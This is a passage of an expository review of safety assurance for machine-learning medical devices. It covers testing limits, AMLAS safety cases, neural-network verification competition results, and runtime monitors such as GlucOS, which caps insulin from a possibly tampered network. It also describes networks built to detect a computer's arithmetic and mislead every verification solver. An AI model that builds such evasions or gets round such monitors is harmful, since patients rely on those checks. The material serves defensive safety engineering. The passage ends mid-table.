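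A good development record doesn't help much either. Suppose a company has used the same method for five products and all five met their reliability target. Starting from no prior opinion, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives the next product a six in seven chance of meeting it. A one in seven chance of missing the target is far too high to support a claim about failures in ten million hours. They find that combining a good record with a clean test gives only modestly more confidence than either alone.

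### When a weaker claim is enough

The obvious objection is that a watch can be held to a lower standard than an aircraft. Passengers were reasonably safe before computers took over the controls, so new flight software has to match a very good record. People have almost no protection from cardiac arrest without a detector, so its maker may need to claim only that it catches more than half of arrests, and a trial of ordinary size can support that claim.

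This reply is mostly right. Littlewood and Strigini themselves say that a moderately dependable surgical robot could reduce risk, because the human work it replaces often goes wrong. They also cite British nuclear guidelines under which designers may never assume that safety software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. If a plant needs better protection than that, it has to come from something other than the software. Littlewood and Strigini say that accepting a weaker requirement is a social and political decision about risk, and that nobody should present it as a technical finding.

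However, the reply depends on the device adding to existing protection. Google's manual warns that the pulse feature doesn't replace a heart monitor that a doctor has prescribed. If a wearer gives up such a monitor, or a daughter stops phoning her father every evening because he has the watch, being better than nothing is no longer enough, and the watch has to do at least as well as whatever it replaced.

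The reply also covers only missed events. It doesn't cover false calls, which also burden people who don't own the watch, or devices that can injure a healthy user by acting. Someone with diabetes who doses insulin by hand already has a treatment that works most of the time, and a controller could deliver a fatal overdose while they sleep. An airbag that inflates by mistake may cause a crash. For these devices, the required failure rate can easily be lower than a trial can demonstrate.

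### Adding up different kinds of evidence

In those cases, the maker can try to reduce what the trial has to prove. Suppose a separate limit on insulin doses stops 999 of every 1,000 dangerous commands. The learned controller could then issue one dangerous command every 10,000 hours, and the system would still meet the target of one dangerous failure in ten million hours. Supporting this weaker requirement takes about 30,000 hours without a dangerous command, or less than two weeks with 100 patients. But someone also has to show that the limit catches 99.9% of this controller's dangerous commands, and that it doesn't fail in the same situations as the controller.

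A safety case begins with a claim, such as "this pump is acceptably safe for adults with type 1 diabetes", and divides it into smaller claims until direct evidence supports each one. The evidence can include trials, laboratory measurements, records of how the developers chose their data, and mathematical proofs. The case also states the conditions under which the claim holds. Nuclear, rail and aerospace companies have used safety cases for years.

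*Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes AMLAS, a six-stage method from the University of York for writing a safety case for a learned component. The method is meant mainly for models that developers train on labelled examples before release, which include most of the detectors in personal devices. The paper's worked example is a camera system that recognises stop signs. The fall detector example below follows the same stages, with invented requirements.

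The developers begin with scoping, in which they describe the device, its users and what can go wrong. Take a watch for people over 70 who live alone, where the main danger is lying on the floor for hours after a fall. The team might require the watch to detect 90% of falls after which the wearer stays down, and to make no more than one false call per user-year. If wearers cancel nine in ten false alerts, the detector can raise ten a year and still meet that limit. The team sets these requirements without reference to a neural network. For the stop sign, Paterson and colleagues start from how many signs a careful driver misses and what distance a car needs to stop. From these they derive a requirement that the component recognise the sign in 95% of video frames within 80 metres.

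**Requirements for the model.** The team then translates these into quantities that it can measure on a network. A detector that classifies one window of data every second processes 31.5 million windows a year, so a limit of ten false alerts a year allows one error in about three million windows. The developers might decide to require more than one positive window before raising an alert. AMLAS also calls for robustness requirements, which list the conditions in which the model has to keep performing. For falls, these could include a loose strap, a walking frame, a carpet, and a slow slide from a chair. The team then uses domain experts or a simulation to check that a model meeting these requirements would give the wearer the protection defined during scoping.

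AMLAS judges data by relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance. Recordings of students deliberately falling onto a gym mat are accurate enough but not very relevant to an 80-year-old falling in a bathroom. Completeness is the hardest to achieve. For the stop sign, Paterson and colleagues list six features of weather, lighting and damage, with three or four levels each, and ask for samples of every viable combination. There are 1,728 combinations, including impossible ones. They fill some gaps with synthetic images, which again raises the question of whether an imitation is good enough. The team divides its data into a development set, an internal test set and a verification set that the developers never see.

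At the training stage, the developers log why they chose a type of model, its settings and its training method. Several candidates will usually pass the internal tests, some missing fewer falls and others raising fewer false alerts. The log should explain the choice between them in terms of how each kind of error affects the wearer.

**Verification.** People who didn't build the model now test it on the data that the developers haven't seen. Paterson and colleagues want them to collect this data with an "adversarial mindset", over-representing difficult but realistic cases. A tester might drop heavily into an armchair, throw the watch onto a bed, or slide down a wall without any impact. By the arithmetic at the start of this section, about 30 falls without a miss would support a miss rate below 10% overall, but supporting the same claim separately for stairs, beds and bathrooms would take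 about 30 falls in each setting. The team may also add proofs about small changes to the input if the tools can handle the network.

**Deployment.** The developers move the model from their computers to the watch. Software libraries for small devices often store the network's numbers less precisely, so the testers have to repeat their work on the real hardware. The developers also write down what they assumed about the sensors and the wearers, and plan how to notice when an assumption stops being true. In one use of AMLAS, on software that supports prostate cancer diagnosis, deployment revealed a hazard the original analysis had missed. The software could correctly report cancer but mark too little of the affected tissue.

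A fall detector that had gone through all this would be easier to question than one with only a sensitivity figure, because a reviewer could look up where the fall data came from or why the team accepted a certain number of false alerts. There is less evidence that the detector would be safer. Paterson and colleagues point to uses of the method in sepsis treatment, emergency braking and wildfire alerts, which show that people can apply it to quite different systems, but they don't report whether products built with it fail less often. They also leave some basic questions open, including how to set precise metrics and how to justify the data requirements on safety grounds.

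### A safety case for an artificial pancreas

*Towards Developing Safety Assurance Cases for Learning-Enabled Medical Cyber-Physical Systems* (Bagheri, Lamp and colleagues, 2022) presents a safety assurance case for a system that predicts blood sugar and doses insulin. The researchers built on an earlier version of the York method. They argued that the predictions are accurate and that, if the predictions are accurate, the controller doses safely. They concentrated on the first claim and trained a small neural network to predict glucose for the next 30 minutes from an hour of glucose, insulin and meal data.

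All the data came from a simulator with 30 virtual patients. The team discarded ten of them because their records included negative glucose values, which are physically impossible. The normal glucose range is 70 to 180 mg/dL. The network's typical error on test data was 3 mg/dL, well below the limit of 12 that the team had taken from earlier work.

The team then used a verification program to check whether the network had learned some basic physiology, such as that a large meal raises glucose and insulin lowers it. The network violated every property they checked. Its low average error had hidden this, perhaps because 99.75% of the samples were in the normal range, where a network can do well without learning much about extremes. This is good evidence that a safety case can find problems that an accuracy test misses.

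The team then narrowed the properties and adjusted the ranges and thresholds by trial and error until some of the properties held. In one case, they showed that if a patient's glucose has stayed between 211 and 220 for an hour and the patient has just received a large dose of insulin, the network will not predict a value above 230 half an hour later. The network could still predict a rise after insulin without violating this property. No property in the reported results covers readings below 109, although the most immediate danger from too much insulin starts below 70.

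Bagheri and colleagues disclose these changes and present the work as preliminary. They list several data requirements they failed to meet, such as including exercise, and they leave the deployment part of the argument undeveloped. A company selling a product could follow the same process and publish only the final list of properties, each marked "satisfied".

### The risk of arguing for a conclusion

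Critics of safety cases worry about confirmation bias, the tendency to notice what supports a belief and overlook what doesn't. A safety case starts from the claim that a device is safe, and its writers look for evidence to support it. Even honest writers may stop looking once every box in the diagram is filled. Confirmation bias affects trials too, but a trial can produce a bad result, whereas someone writing an argument can often adjust a claim until the evidence fits.

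AMLAS deals with part of the problem by separating the people and data used for verification from those used for development, and by requiring difficult test cases. Some safety researchers go further and write "defeaters" into the argument, which are specific reasons why a claim might be false. For the fall detector, one defeater would be "The volunteers knew they were about to fall", and the company would have to answer it or weaken its claim. Littlewood and Strigini recommend searching a design directly for dangerous failures, which also gives the analyst something to find besides evidence that supports the claim.

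Fixing the thresholds before running the tests would have prevented the adjustments in the pancreas example, and it takes little effort. Fitbit did something similar when it locked its algorithm before the final evaluation. It is harder to make reviewers independent when the manufacturer pays them. There is also not much data on which remedies work. In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini complained that nobody was collecting figures on how often a "proved" property turned out to be false. They also want the writers of a safety case to state their confidence in each claim as a probability. A reader could then see that a claim about one failure in ten million hours came with, say, 60% confidence, although stating the number wouldn't make a weak argument stronger.

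### What the National Academies and the standards ask for

The National Academies reached a similar position in 2025, concluding that perception systems built with machine learning "will never be perfect" and that designers have to plan for their errors. They also found that formal methods don't scale to large networks, so verification has to rely on testing instead. The tests should cover the intended conditions of use, estimate error rates and look for misleading patterns that the network may have learned. For example, one system for telling bears from dogs relied on snow in the background.

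A safety case based largely on tests is subject to the limits of testing. It can only work within those limits, for example by showing that other parts of the device will handle the errors that the tests can't rule out. But this is hard to show. The National Academies want a system to recognise when it is outside its intended conditions and refuse to operate, but the part that recognises this can also be wrong. In a simple version of this problem, a Pixel Watch lying on a table can register as worn.

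Functional-safety standards, which apply where safety depends on electronics and software working correctly, were mostly written for conventional programs. The general standard, IEC 61508, sets four safety integrity levels. For a function that works continuously, level 3 requires a dangerous failure rate below one in ten million per hour, the same target as in the insulin example. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the standard highly recommends statistical testing for validation at level 4, the strictest, but notes that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. It also prescribes stricter development practices at higher levels. Littlewood and Strigini were astonished that the standard's users still couldn't agree on what failure rate these practices justify claiming.

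ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in 2024, deals with AI in safety functions. It sorts AI technology into three classes:

- Class I, which engineers can develop and review under existing safety standards.
- Class II, which existing standards don't fully cover, but for which engineers can identify additional methods that reduce the risk enough.
- Class III, for which no such set of methods is known.

A neural network that detects falls would probably belong in Class II at best. The document is a technical report, so it offers guidance but sets no requirements. ISO and IEC have begun work on a technical specification, TS 22440, to follow it.

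Road vehicles are further ahead. UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case, and Bagheri and colleagues found that it was the only standard they reviewed that offered a way to evaluate machine learning. For medical devices, they cite 2014 FDA guidance suggesting that infusion pump makers submit an assurance case, a broader term for the same kind of argument. England's National Health Service has published guidance on using AMLAS in healthcare. The special controls for the Pixel Watch's pulse feature don't require such an argument.

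## The case for proving properties of the network

A test of an insulin controller covers only the glucose readings that occur during the test, while a proof can cover every reading in a range, including combinations that no patient has had yet. A proof also doesn't require waiting 3,400 years for the result. Researchers in formal methods, who use mathematical logic to check software and hardware, want to apply such proofs to the learned component itself.

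Malhotra, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Future of Safety for SaMD* (software as a medical device), argue for using proof in artificial organs because testing reaches only the failures somebody thought of in advance. A failed proof can also return the exact input that breaks the software. The paper's contributors include the chief executive of a verification company. Its success stories, such as the driverless trains on Line 14 of the Paris Métro, all concern ordinary code. Proving properties of a neural network still requires somebody to state what the outputs should be and a program to reason about thousands or millions of fitted numbers.

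### What a solver checks

Once training ends, a network is a fixed function f that turns an input x into an output f(x). A safety property consists of a set of inputs X, a set of acceptable outputs S, and the claim that

for every x in X, f(x) is in S

For an insulin controller, X might contain every combination of readings with glucose below 70 mg/dL, and S might contain only a dose of zero. A solver, the program that checks the property, proves it, finds a counterexample (an input in X whose output is outside S), or runs out of time.

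Local robustness is a related property that starts from one recorded input x₀. The claim is that small changes to the recording can't alter the decision:

for every x in which each reading is within ε of the same reading in x₀, decision(x) = decision(x₀)

Here ε is the largest change allowed in any single reading.

A network with one input and two hidden units is small enough to check by hand:

f(x) = ReLU(2x − 1) − ReLU(x − 1)

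ReLU, a common building block of neural networks, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Suppose x is a sensor reading and the device sounds an alarm when f(x) is 0.5 or more. At a recorded reading of 0.5, f(x) is 0 and the alarm stays silent. To find out whether an error of up to 0.1 could set it off, take all readings in [0.4, 0.6] at once and calculate the lowest and highest value at each step:

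- 2x − 1 lies in [−0.2, 0.2], so its ReLU lies in [0, 0.2].
- x − 1 lies in [−0.6, −0.4], so its ReLU is always 0.
- f(x) therefore lies in [0, 0.2].

The upper bound is below 0.5, so no reading between 0.4 and 0.6 can trigger the alarm. This proves local robustness at 0.5 for ε = 0.1, using a few subtractions to cover infinitely many inputs.

### When the bounds are too wide

Now suppose the designer wants to prove that the alarm always sounds for readings in [1, 2]. The first ReLU's output lies in [1, 3] and the second's in [0, 1]. These bounds put their difference between 1 − 1 = 0 and 3 − 0 = 3. That range includes values on both sides of the threshold, so it doesn't prove that the alarm always sounds.

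Yet the property is true. For x of at least 1, neither ReLU changes its input, so f(x) = (2x − 1) − (x − 1) = x. The true range is [1, 2], and the alarm sounds every time.

The calculation went wrong by treating the two terms as independent. An output of 0 would require the first term's value at x = 1 and the second term's value at x = 2. The result is an over-approximation, a range that contains every possible output and some impossible ones. This kind of error is safe because it can't lead the method to prove a false property, though it can keep the method from proving a true one.

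Splitting the input range tightens the bound. On [1, 1.5] the same arithmetic gives [0.5, 2], and on [1.5, 2] it gives [1, 2.5]. Together, the two calculations prove that the output is at least 0.5, which the single calculation couldn't prove.

The computation needed for splitting grows quickly with the number of inputs. The Empatica seizure model uses 40 features, and halving the range of each one once would produce about 1.1 trillion boxes. Katz, Julian and colleagues (2021), in *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers*, reduced the computation for aircraft collision-avoidance networks by splitting a box only if the network could give more than one instruction inside it. They also ran the network at the corners of each box first. If two corners led to different instructions, they split the box without running the solver on it.

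Exact solvers can instead split the problem into cases according to whether each ReLU passes its input on or outputs zero. Once this is fixed for every ReLU, the network reduces to linear equations that standard methods can solve. But n undecided ReLUs allow up to 2ⁿ cases, which is about 6 × 10⁵⁷ for n = 192. The best solvers avoid most of this work by using quickly computed bounds to rule out whole groups of cases and splitting only where the bounds are too loose. They also use tighter bounds than plain intervals, for example by tracking how each unit depends on the input. In the small network above, this tracking would give exactly f(x) = x on [1, 2] without any splitting.

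### What current solvers can handle

An annual competition tests verification tools on problems that each consist of a network, a property and a time limit. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports that the winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track (94%), proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182. The table shows its results on five of the test sets.

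| Task | Fitted numbers in each network | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsettled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Advice to aircraft on avoiding collisions | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts, from sensor data | 60,000–262,000 | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| Image recognition with the network VGG16 | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Image recognition with small transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
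| Traffic sign recognition | 0.9–1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |

A network's size alone is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The solver settled every VGG16 problem, although some of these allowed changes to only a single pixel. It left more than a third of the transformer problems unsettled, even though those networks were about 2,000 times smaller. Transformers combine their inputs in more complicated ways than ReLU networks do, which makes tight bounds harder to calculate.

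Several teams that propose test sets also filter out easy problems, so these percentages don't describe networks in general. In a set of image classifiers trained to be easy to verify, α,β-CROWN settled only 38 of 60 problems. The set's designer had first run the solver on 60,000 problems from the same networks, allowing 1,000 seconds for each, and it left only 5% unfinished. He then deliberately picked many of the slow ones for the set.

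The National Academies concluded in 2025 that formal methods don't scale to large networks. That conclusion therefore needs some qualification, and it matters less for a wristband than for a car. The aircraft-parts networks take 400 to 800 sensor values and are probably the competition's closest match to a wearable detector. Seven tools settled all 62 problems on these networks. However, the robustness problems in that set changed only 2 to 16 values at a time, while a loose strap would affect every value.

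Some of the solvers' answers were wrong. The organisers gave 10 points for a correct answer and took away 150 for an incorrect one. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, had 94 answers that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample, and the winner had one. The second-placed tool, Vibecheck, had none, although its developers had an AI coding agent write it over two months. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, so a bad one does little harm, but a false proof is much harder to spot. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, against the winner's 123, but the problem set's designers had already removed most cases with counterexamples. A program that always answered "proved" would have got the same score. Ladner and colleagues warn that this set may not expose false proofs, and they hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can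 check.

### An antibiotic dose with a proven ceiling

Vancomycin is an antibiotic for severe infections. Too much can damage the kidneys, and too little may leave the infection untreated. *Vancomycert* (Sirman, Conway and colleagues, 2026) describes a network trained to choose doses, with a proof that, in a model of the body, the network never pushes the drug's concentration above a set limit. This is a research case study, and nobody sells a device based on it, but the problem has a lot in common with insulin dosing.

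The network takes the drug's current blood concentration and the patient's body temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight. It uses two hidden layers of 128 and 64 units to calculate a dose every 12 hours. It has about 9,000 parameters, fewer than the aircraft networks that competition solvers now handle in seconds. All the training data came from a simulation in which a rule-based controller treated 50 virtual patients for 24 days.

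The body model has one compartment, meaning that it treats the body as a single container of volume V. The patient swallows a dose D, which enters the blood at a rate set by kₐ and leaves it at a rate set by kₑ. At time t, that dose contributes a concentration of

C(D, t) = D · kₐ / (V · (kₐ − kₑ)) · (e^(−kₑt) − e^(−kₐt))

The contribution rises to a peak at t* = ln(kₐ/kₑ) / (kₐ − kₑ) and then falls. The total concentration is the sum of the contributions from all doses.

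The property that the network has to satisfy concerns a single decision. If the present concentration is c, then

c + C(f(c), t*) ≤ C_safe

The current concentration plus the new dose's peak must stay within the limit. With kₐ = 3.5 and kₑ = 4.5, the values in a published example, the peak is about 0.32 · D/V. Suppose the limit is 20 mg per litre, the patient's current concentration is 15 mg per litre, and V is 50 litres. The new dose can then add at most 5 mg per litre, so the network's dose must not exceed about 775 mg.

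Two programs shared the proof. Marabou, a solver, can reason about the network's thousands of fitted numbers, but only for one decision at a time and only with linear constraints. Rocq, a proof assistant, checks each step of a mathematical proof that people write. It can handle exponentials and an unlimited series of doses, though it isn't suited to working through a network. Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*, who describe the same case, write the general scheme as

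ψ(N) and, for every f, if ψ(f) then Φ(W(S(f)))

The proof has two parts. The verifier Marabou proves that the network (N) satisfies a property of each single decision (ψ). The proof assistant Rocq then proves that any controller satisfying ψ, whether or not it is a network, keeps the whole treatment safe (Φ) when combined with the ordinary software around it (S) and the model of the outside world (W). A language called Vehicle translates a single written specification for both programs, so that they don't prove slightly different things.

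The Rocq proof goes from one dose to the next. When a dose is due, the concentration is within the limit. Earlier doses have already passed their peaks, so their combined contribution can only fall. The new dose adds at most its own peak, and ψ guarantees that adding this peak keeps the concentration within the limit. The concentration is therefore still within the limit when the next dose is due, and the same argument applies.

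Marabou returned "Yes", and the Rocq proof took about 1,200 lines. The team had to adjust the property first, because Marabou can't handle strict inequalities. Below 99% of the limit, they required the total to stay strictly under it. Above 99%, they required the dose to be smaller than a tiny amount they count as zero.

The guarantee has no time limit. Daggitt and colleagues note that automatic tools for verifying a network together with its surroundings rarely get beyond a few hundred steps. For an antibiotic that patients take every 12 hours, a few hundred steps would cover months. The difference would matter more for an insulin pump that doses every five minutes, where 300 steps cover 25 hours.

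The property ψ doesn't require the treatment to work. A network that gave almost no drug would satisfy it, and the patient could die of the infection. Sirman and colleagues didn't evaluate how well their network doses, since they only wanted to show that a network could meet the specification. A real product would need trials to evaluate its dosing, or at least a second property that sets a minimum dose.

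### What the dosing proof depends on

Real patients don't follow the one-compartment equation exactly, and more accurate models of vancomycin have several compartments. The proof also assumes that patients swallow the drug, but doctors usually give vancomycin into a vein for severe infections because the gut absorbs very little of it. The equation would need to change before the result applied to patients treated this way.

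The formal theorem also adds up only the controller's own doses. It omits what remains of any drug already in the blood at the start, even though the network uses that starting concentration to choose the first dose. The same reasoning should cover the leftover drug as long as its concentration is falling, so the gap looks easy to fix. Still, it shows how a correct proof can cover slightly less than its description suggests.

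The Marabou result applies only to patients aged 18 to 89 who weigh 50 to 100 kg and have temperatures of 36.5 to 40 °C and white cell counts of 7,500 to 20,000 per microlitre. A count of 6,000 is normal, so a patient who recovers could leave the proven range. The Rocq proof holds for any positive kₐ and kₑ that differ from each other, but Marabou needs specific values and has to be rerun for each new set. It also uses one value of V for all weights, because letting V vary with weight would make the property non-linear. A small patient has less volume to dilute the dose, so the check is only safe if the chosen V is low enough.

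The argument also requires that patients wait until one dose has peaked before taking the next, because until then the earlier dose is still adding to the total.

The measurements also have to be accurate. Suppose the true concentration is 19 mg per litre, the limit is 20, and the sensor reads 10% low. The controller receives a reading of 17.1 and may give a dose that adds 2.9, which raises the true concentration to 21.9. A proof can allow for such errors if they have a known bound. In another example from Daggitt and colleagues, a network steers a car in a crosswind, and the proof that it stays on the road allows the position sensor to be wrong by up to 0.25 units. The dosing proof has no such allowance. If no firm bound is available, the method of Katz and colleagues can calculate an upper limit on the probability of reaching a dangerous state, but it needs a trustworthy model of how likely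 each outcome is.

Finally, the device has to run the same network that the solver checked. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, point out that solvers' proofs assume exact arithmetic, while computers round their numbers. They built networks that detect the order and precision of a computer's calculations and change their behavior accordingly, and these networks misled every solver they tested. An honest manufacturer wouldn't build such a network, and ordinary rounding would rarely change a dose by much. The compression that small devices often need changes the network more, so the solver should check the compressed version. Rocq also accepts Marabou's answer without rechecking it, so a bug in Marabou could invalidate the result.

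Most of these assumptions are easier to examine than a vague claim that the controller is safe, which may be the method's main practical benefit. An insulin version would need more assumptions, because food and exercise also change glucose levels. The proof may not be worth the trouble here, since the property amounts to a ceiling on each dose, and a few lines of ordinary code could impose the same ceiling on any network.

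### No formula for a fall

The dosing property can be stated because it depends on the concentration, which is one of the network's inputs. A fall detector's inputs are accelerations, and none of them directly indicates a fall. To prove that the detector catches every fall, somebody would have to define the set X of all recordings that contain one.

Researchers on self-driving cars met this problem when defining pedestrians. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) starts from a dictionary definition, "a person going on foot", which leaves out people in wheelchairs. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) considers defining a pedestrian by legs, torso, arms and head, but each of those would then need a definition in terms of pixels. A fall could be defined as an impact after which the person lies still, but those terms also need definitions, and falls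 without an impact would be left out.

*CAMUS* (2019) makes the more basic objection that anyone who could always determine the right answer from the input would already have solved the detection problem. If a formula could identify every cardiac arrest from the light signal at the wrist, the manufacturer could put that formula in the watch instead of the network.

The paper suggests including in the proof a simulator that turns a description, such as "an adult falls sideways from a chair", into sensor readings. The property then covers every recording that the simulator can make from such descriptions. In a similar set of problems from the 2026 competition, one network generates pictures of a road with a vehicle at a chosen distance, another estimates the distance from the picture, and the solver checks whether the estimate is close enough. The two best tools settled 20 of the 21 problems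 and found counterexamples in 12. The value of such a proof depends on how realistic the generator is, and a simulated fall may leave out whatever makes a real one hard to recognise.

*VERIFAI* (2019) calls a formal specification for such components "extremely difficult, if not impossible" and instead places the requirement on the whole system. A car could be required never to hit anyone, whatever its camera software reports. A watch might be required to place a call within a minute of the wearer's pulse stopping. This requirement is easy to write down, but checking it still takes a model of the wearer and the sensor.

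Developers can also prove modest properties that any sensible detector should have. A perfectly steady accelerometer signal should never count as a fall. If the pulse signal gets weaker and nothing else changes, the estimated probability of a lost pulse shouldn't drop. The aircraft-parts problems in the competition include properties of this second type, so solvers can already check them on networks that read sensor data. Such checks can expose serious mistakes, as they did in Bagheri and colleagues' artificial pancreas network, but a detector could pass them all and still miss many falls.

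### What robustness proofs can still say

Checking local robustness doesn't require a definition of a fall, because a person has already labelled the recording. If a recording contains a real fall and the detector recognises it, a solver can check whether the detector would still recognise it after every possible change of up to ε in each reading. The result covers both sensor noise and deliberate changes within that limit.

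*Formal Verification of Local Robustness of a Classification Algorithm* (2025) applies this to networks that look for anomalies in a space system's time series. For each type and strength of disturbance, the study calculated the share of correctly classified signals whose classification provably stayed the same. It then repeated the analysis, ignoring differences in urgency between anomalies, to focus on anomalies that a disturbance could make look normal. The same distinction would suit a medical alarm, since confusing two kinds of seizure matters less than missing a seizure.

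A manufacturer could report, for example, that its detector recognised 90% of recorded falls and that 80% would provably still trigger it with errors of up to 0.05 g in every reading (these figures are invented). A trial can't easily provide the second figure, because nobody could test every combination of errors. But that figure covers only slightly altered versions of the recorded falls. If volunteers staged those falls, a real one may differ from them by much more than ε.

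Robustness also differs from accuracy. A detector that never raises an alarm is perfectly robust, and one that misclassifies a recording may give the same wrong answer when the readings change. Training a network to be robust can make it less accurate. In the competition's set of image classifiers trained for verification, one network was trained to tolerate changes of 2/255 of the brightness scale in each pixel and classified 84% of images correctly. Another with the same design was trained to tolerate changes of 8/255 and classified 57% correctly. The solver could prove that the second network was both correct and stable for 35% of the images.

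A company that wanted robust alarms might therefore have to accept more missed events or more false alarms, and it should report sensitivity and false-alarm rate next to any robustness figure. Developers can also use the recordings that fail the check to see which real falls the detector only just recognised, and so where to collect more data.

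## The case for limiting what the learned component can do

Some engineers would base most of the safety argument on a simple limit, such as a cap on each dose of insulin. They assume that the learned component may be wrong or may have been tampered with, so they make a small, separate part responsible for safety. People can read this part, test it thoroughly and perhaps prove it correct. The learned component still has to be good enough to be useful, but nobody needs to show that it never makes a dangerous mistake.

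### A simple controller behind a complex one

The approach comes from industrial control. In the 1990s many factories and defence systems ran outdated software because a faulty upgrade could stop production or cause an accident. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes the Simplex architecture, which lets engineers replace control software while the machinery keeps running.

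The usual protection was to run the same program on several computers and use the majority output, but this didn't help with upgrades. If engineers upgraded a minority of the computers, even a good change had no effect. If they upgraded a majority and the new version had a bug, the system failed.

The Simplex architecture allows two controllers to give different outputs as long as both satisfy the same safety requirements. Engineers divide the machine's possible states into operational states, mishap states that involve damage or injury, and hazardous states in between. A trusted safety unit monitors the machine and needs no information about how the new controller works inside. If the machine leaves its operational states, a simple controller can take over. In a demonstration, a computer balanced an upside-down pendulum while audience members rewrote its control software and inserted bugs.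 Sha and colleagues report that these changes could improve the balancing but not make it worse.

*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the principle with the example of sorting a list. A fast, unverified program may rearrange the items, but a small verified program prevents it from adding, changing or deleting any. The small program then checks that the items are in order. If they aren't, or if the fast program takes too long, a slow verified program sorts the list. The final list is correct however the first sorting is done, even if a person does it by hand.

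Physical devices rarely allow such a complete check, because nobody can tell at the time whether a steering command or an insulin dose is the right one. Sha's weaker condition lets them carry out a command of unknown quality if the simple controller can still handle the resulting state. On the Boeing 777, a sophisticated flight controller is supposed to keep the aircraft within the range that a second controller, based on the older 747's, can manage. Sha also applies the idea to hospital pumps that give patients morphine when they press a button. Here the patient is the part nobody can verify, so the pump has to be safe however often they press.

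### Three hours of insulin in advance

*GlucOS* (Venugopalan, Vijayanand et al., 2024) applies Simplex to insulin dosing. The system is an iPhone app that connects to a commercial glucose sensor and insulin pump. Every five minutes, two programs receive the recent glucose readings and doses. One, a neural network, predicts how glucose will change, for example after a meal, and proposes an insulin delivery rate. The other, a "reactive safe model", uses a standard feedback formula to propose another rate. It responds only to what the sensor and pump have already recorded, including insulin in the body that is not yet active.

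The design relies on the observation that all correct dosing algorithms deliver the same total over a long enough period, because food determines how much insulin a person needs. A network that correctly predicts a meal therefore gives insulin that the reactive model would have given later. A monitor tracks how much more insulin the network has given over the past three hours than the reactive model would have. It limits the difference to three hours of background insulin, which is the insulin the user needs to absorb the glucose that the body produces without food.

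For somebody who needs one unit an hour, the network can get at most three units ahead of the reactive model. Suppose it is already 2.4 units ahead when it outputs a rate of four units an hour and the reactive model outputs one. A pump command lasts 30 minutes, so the network's command would deliver 2 units and the reactive model's would deliver 0.5. The extra 1.5 units would put the network 3.9 units ahead, so the monitor allows only 0.6 of them, and the pump delivers 1.1 units in the half hour.

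If the meal arrives, it uses up the early insulin. If it doesn't, the body's glucose production can use up three units over the next three hours, provided the pump withholds further insulin. This may also explain why the cap can limit the harm from a network that never stops overdosing. As glucose falls and active insulin builds up, the reactive model reduces its own dose, eventually to zero. The network can then add only three units every three hours, which is what the user needs anyway.

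The first three units are more worrying. If one unit lowers this person's glucose by 40 mg/dL (an invented but ordinary figure), three surplus units with nothing to offset them could lower it by 120, from 150 to a life-threatening 30. Background glucose production should offset much of this drop, but that takes three hours, and the fast-acting insulin in these pumps peaks after one to two hours (Al-Dhaleai, Khan and colleagues, 2026, *Artificial Pancreas and Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery*). Venugopalan and colleagues accept that a wrong prediction could still cause low glucose in the worst case.

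Wrong predictions are common enough for the cap to matter. GlucOS takes its network from *Enabling fully automated insulin delivery through meal detection and size estimation* (Mosquera-Lopez, Wilson and colleagues, 2023). The system in that paper detected 83.3% of meals, on average 25.9 minutes after they began, but one in six of the meals it reported had not happened. If a network's prediction added five extra units of insulin for such a meal, the cap would block at least two of them. For a real meal, the cap would also delay two of the five units until glucose had risen enough for the reactive model to respond.

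The cap is calculated from the background insulin rate, so an error in that rate makes the cap wrong. If somebody entered ten units an hour by mistake, the network could deliver 30 units more than the background amount.

### What the team proved

An open-source insulin system called OpenAPS calculates doses with 1,192 lines of code and 63 settings. The equivalent function in GlucOS has 25 lines, short enough to prove correct. The team rewrote the critical code in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, and used Hoare logic. This method proves statements of the form

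{P} C {Q}

meaning that if condition P is true before code C runs, condition Q is true afterwards. For a dose cap, P and Q could both be "the network is no more than three units ahead". If the proof succeeds for each run of the code, the limit always holds, whatever the network proposes.

The work exposed nine bugs, all outside the core dosing algorithms. They were in parts that had seemed less critical, such as user settings, but they affected the core indirectly, and verifying only the dosing formula would have missed them.

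The proofs also distinguish the user's true glucose from the sensor reading. The true value is a variable in the proofs that the running app doesn't have. The team assumed that the sensor's error stays within the manufacturer's stated bounds.

None of this proves that three extra units are harmless to a particular person. The proofs cover selected parts of an app with 5,100 lines of trusted code. Dafny can't generate Swift, the app's language, so the team translated the corrected version by hand, line by line, and tested each function to check that the two versions matched.

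A software bug can still change a correct dose before it reaches the pump. The driver, which turns a command such as "deliver 3 units" into radio messages, has about 14,500 lines of code. If a bug made it send that command twice, the pump would deliver 6 units. GlucOS compares the outgoing messages with the original command, and if they differ, it blocks further commands and puts the user in control. If the driver fails to pass on a cancellation, the checking code sends it directly. To test these checks, the team attached a pump to a stuffed animal and altered the driver so that it added, dropped and changed commands. The checks caught every manipulation and raised no false alarms during a week of normal use by one person.

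### Simulated overdoses and a real week

Venugopalan and colleagues tested the cap on 21 virtual patients in a simulator they describe as FDA-approved. They measured the share of time with glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL, which the American Diabetes Association recommends keeping above 70%. They multiplied the network's doses by ten to imitate a malicious model.

| Dosing in the simulator | Average time in range |
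| --- | --- |
| Reactive model alone | 82.48% |
| Network alone | 88.44% |
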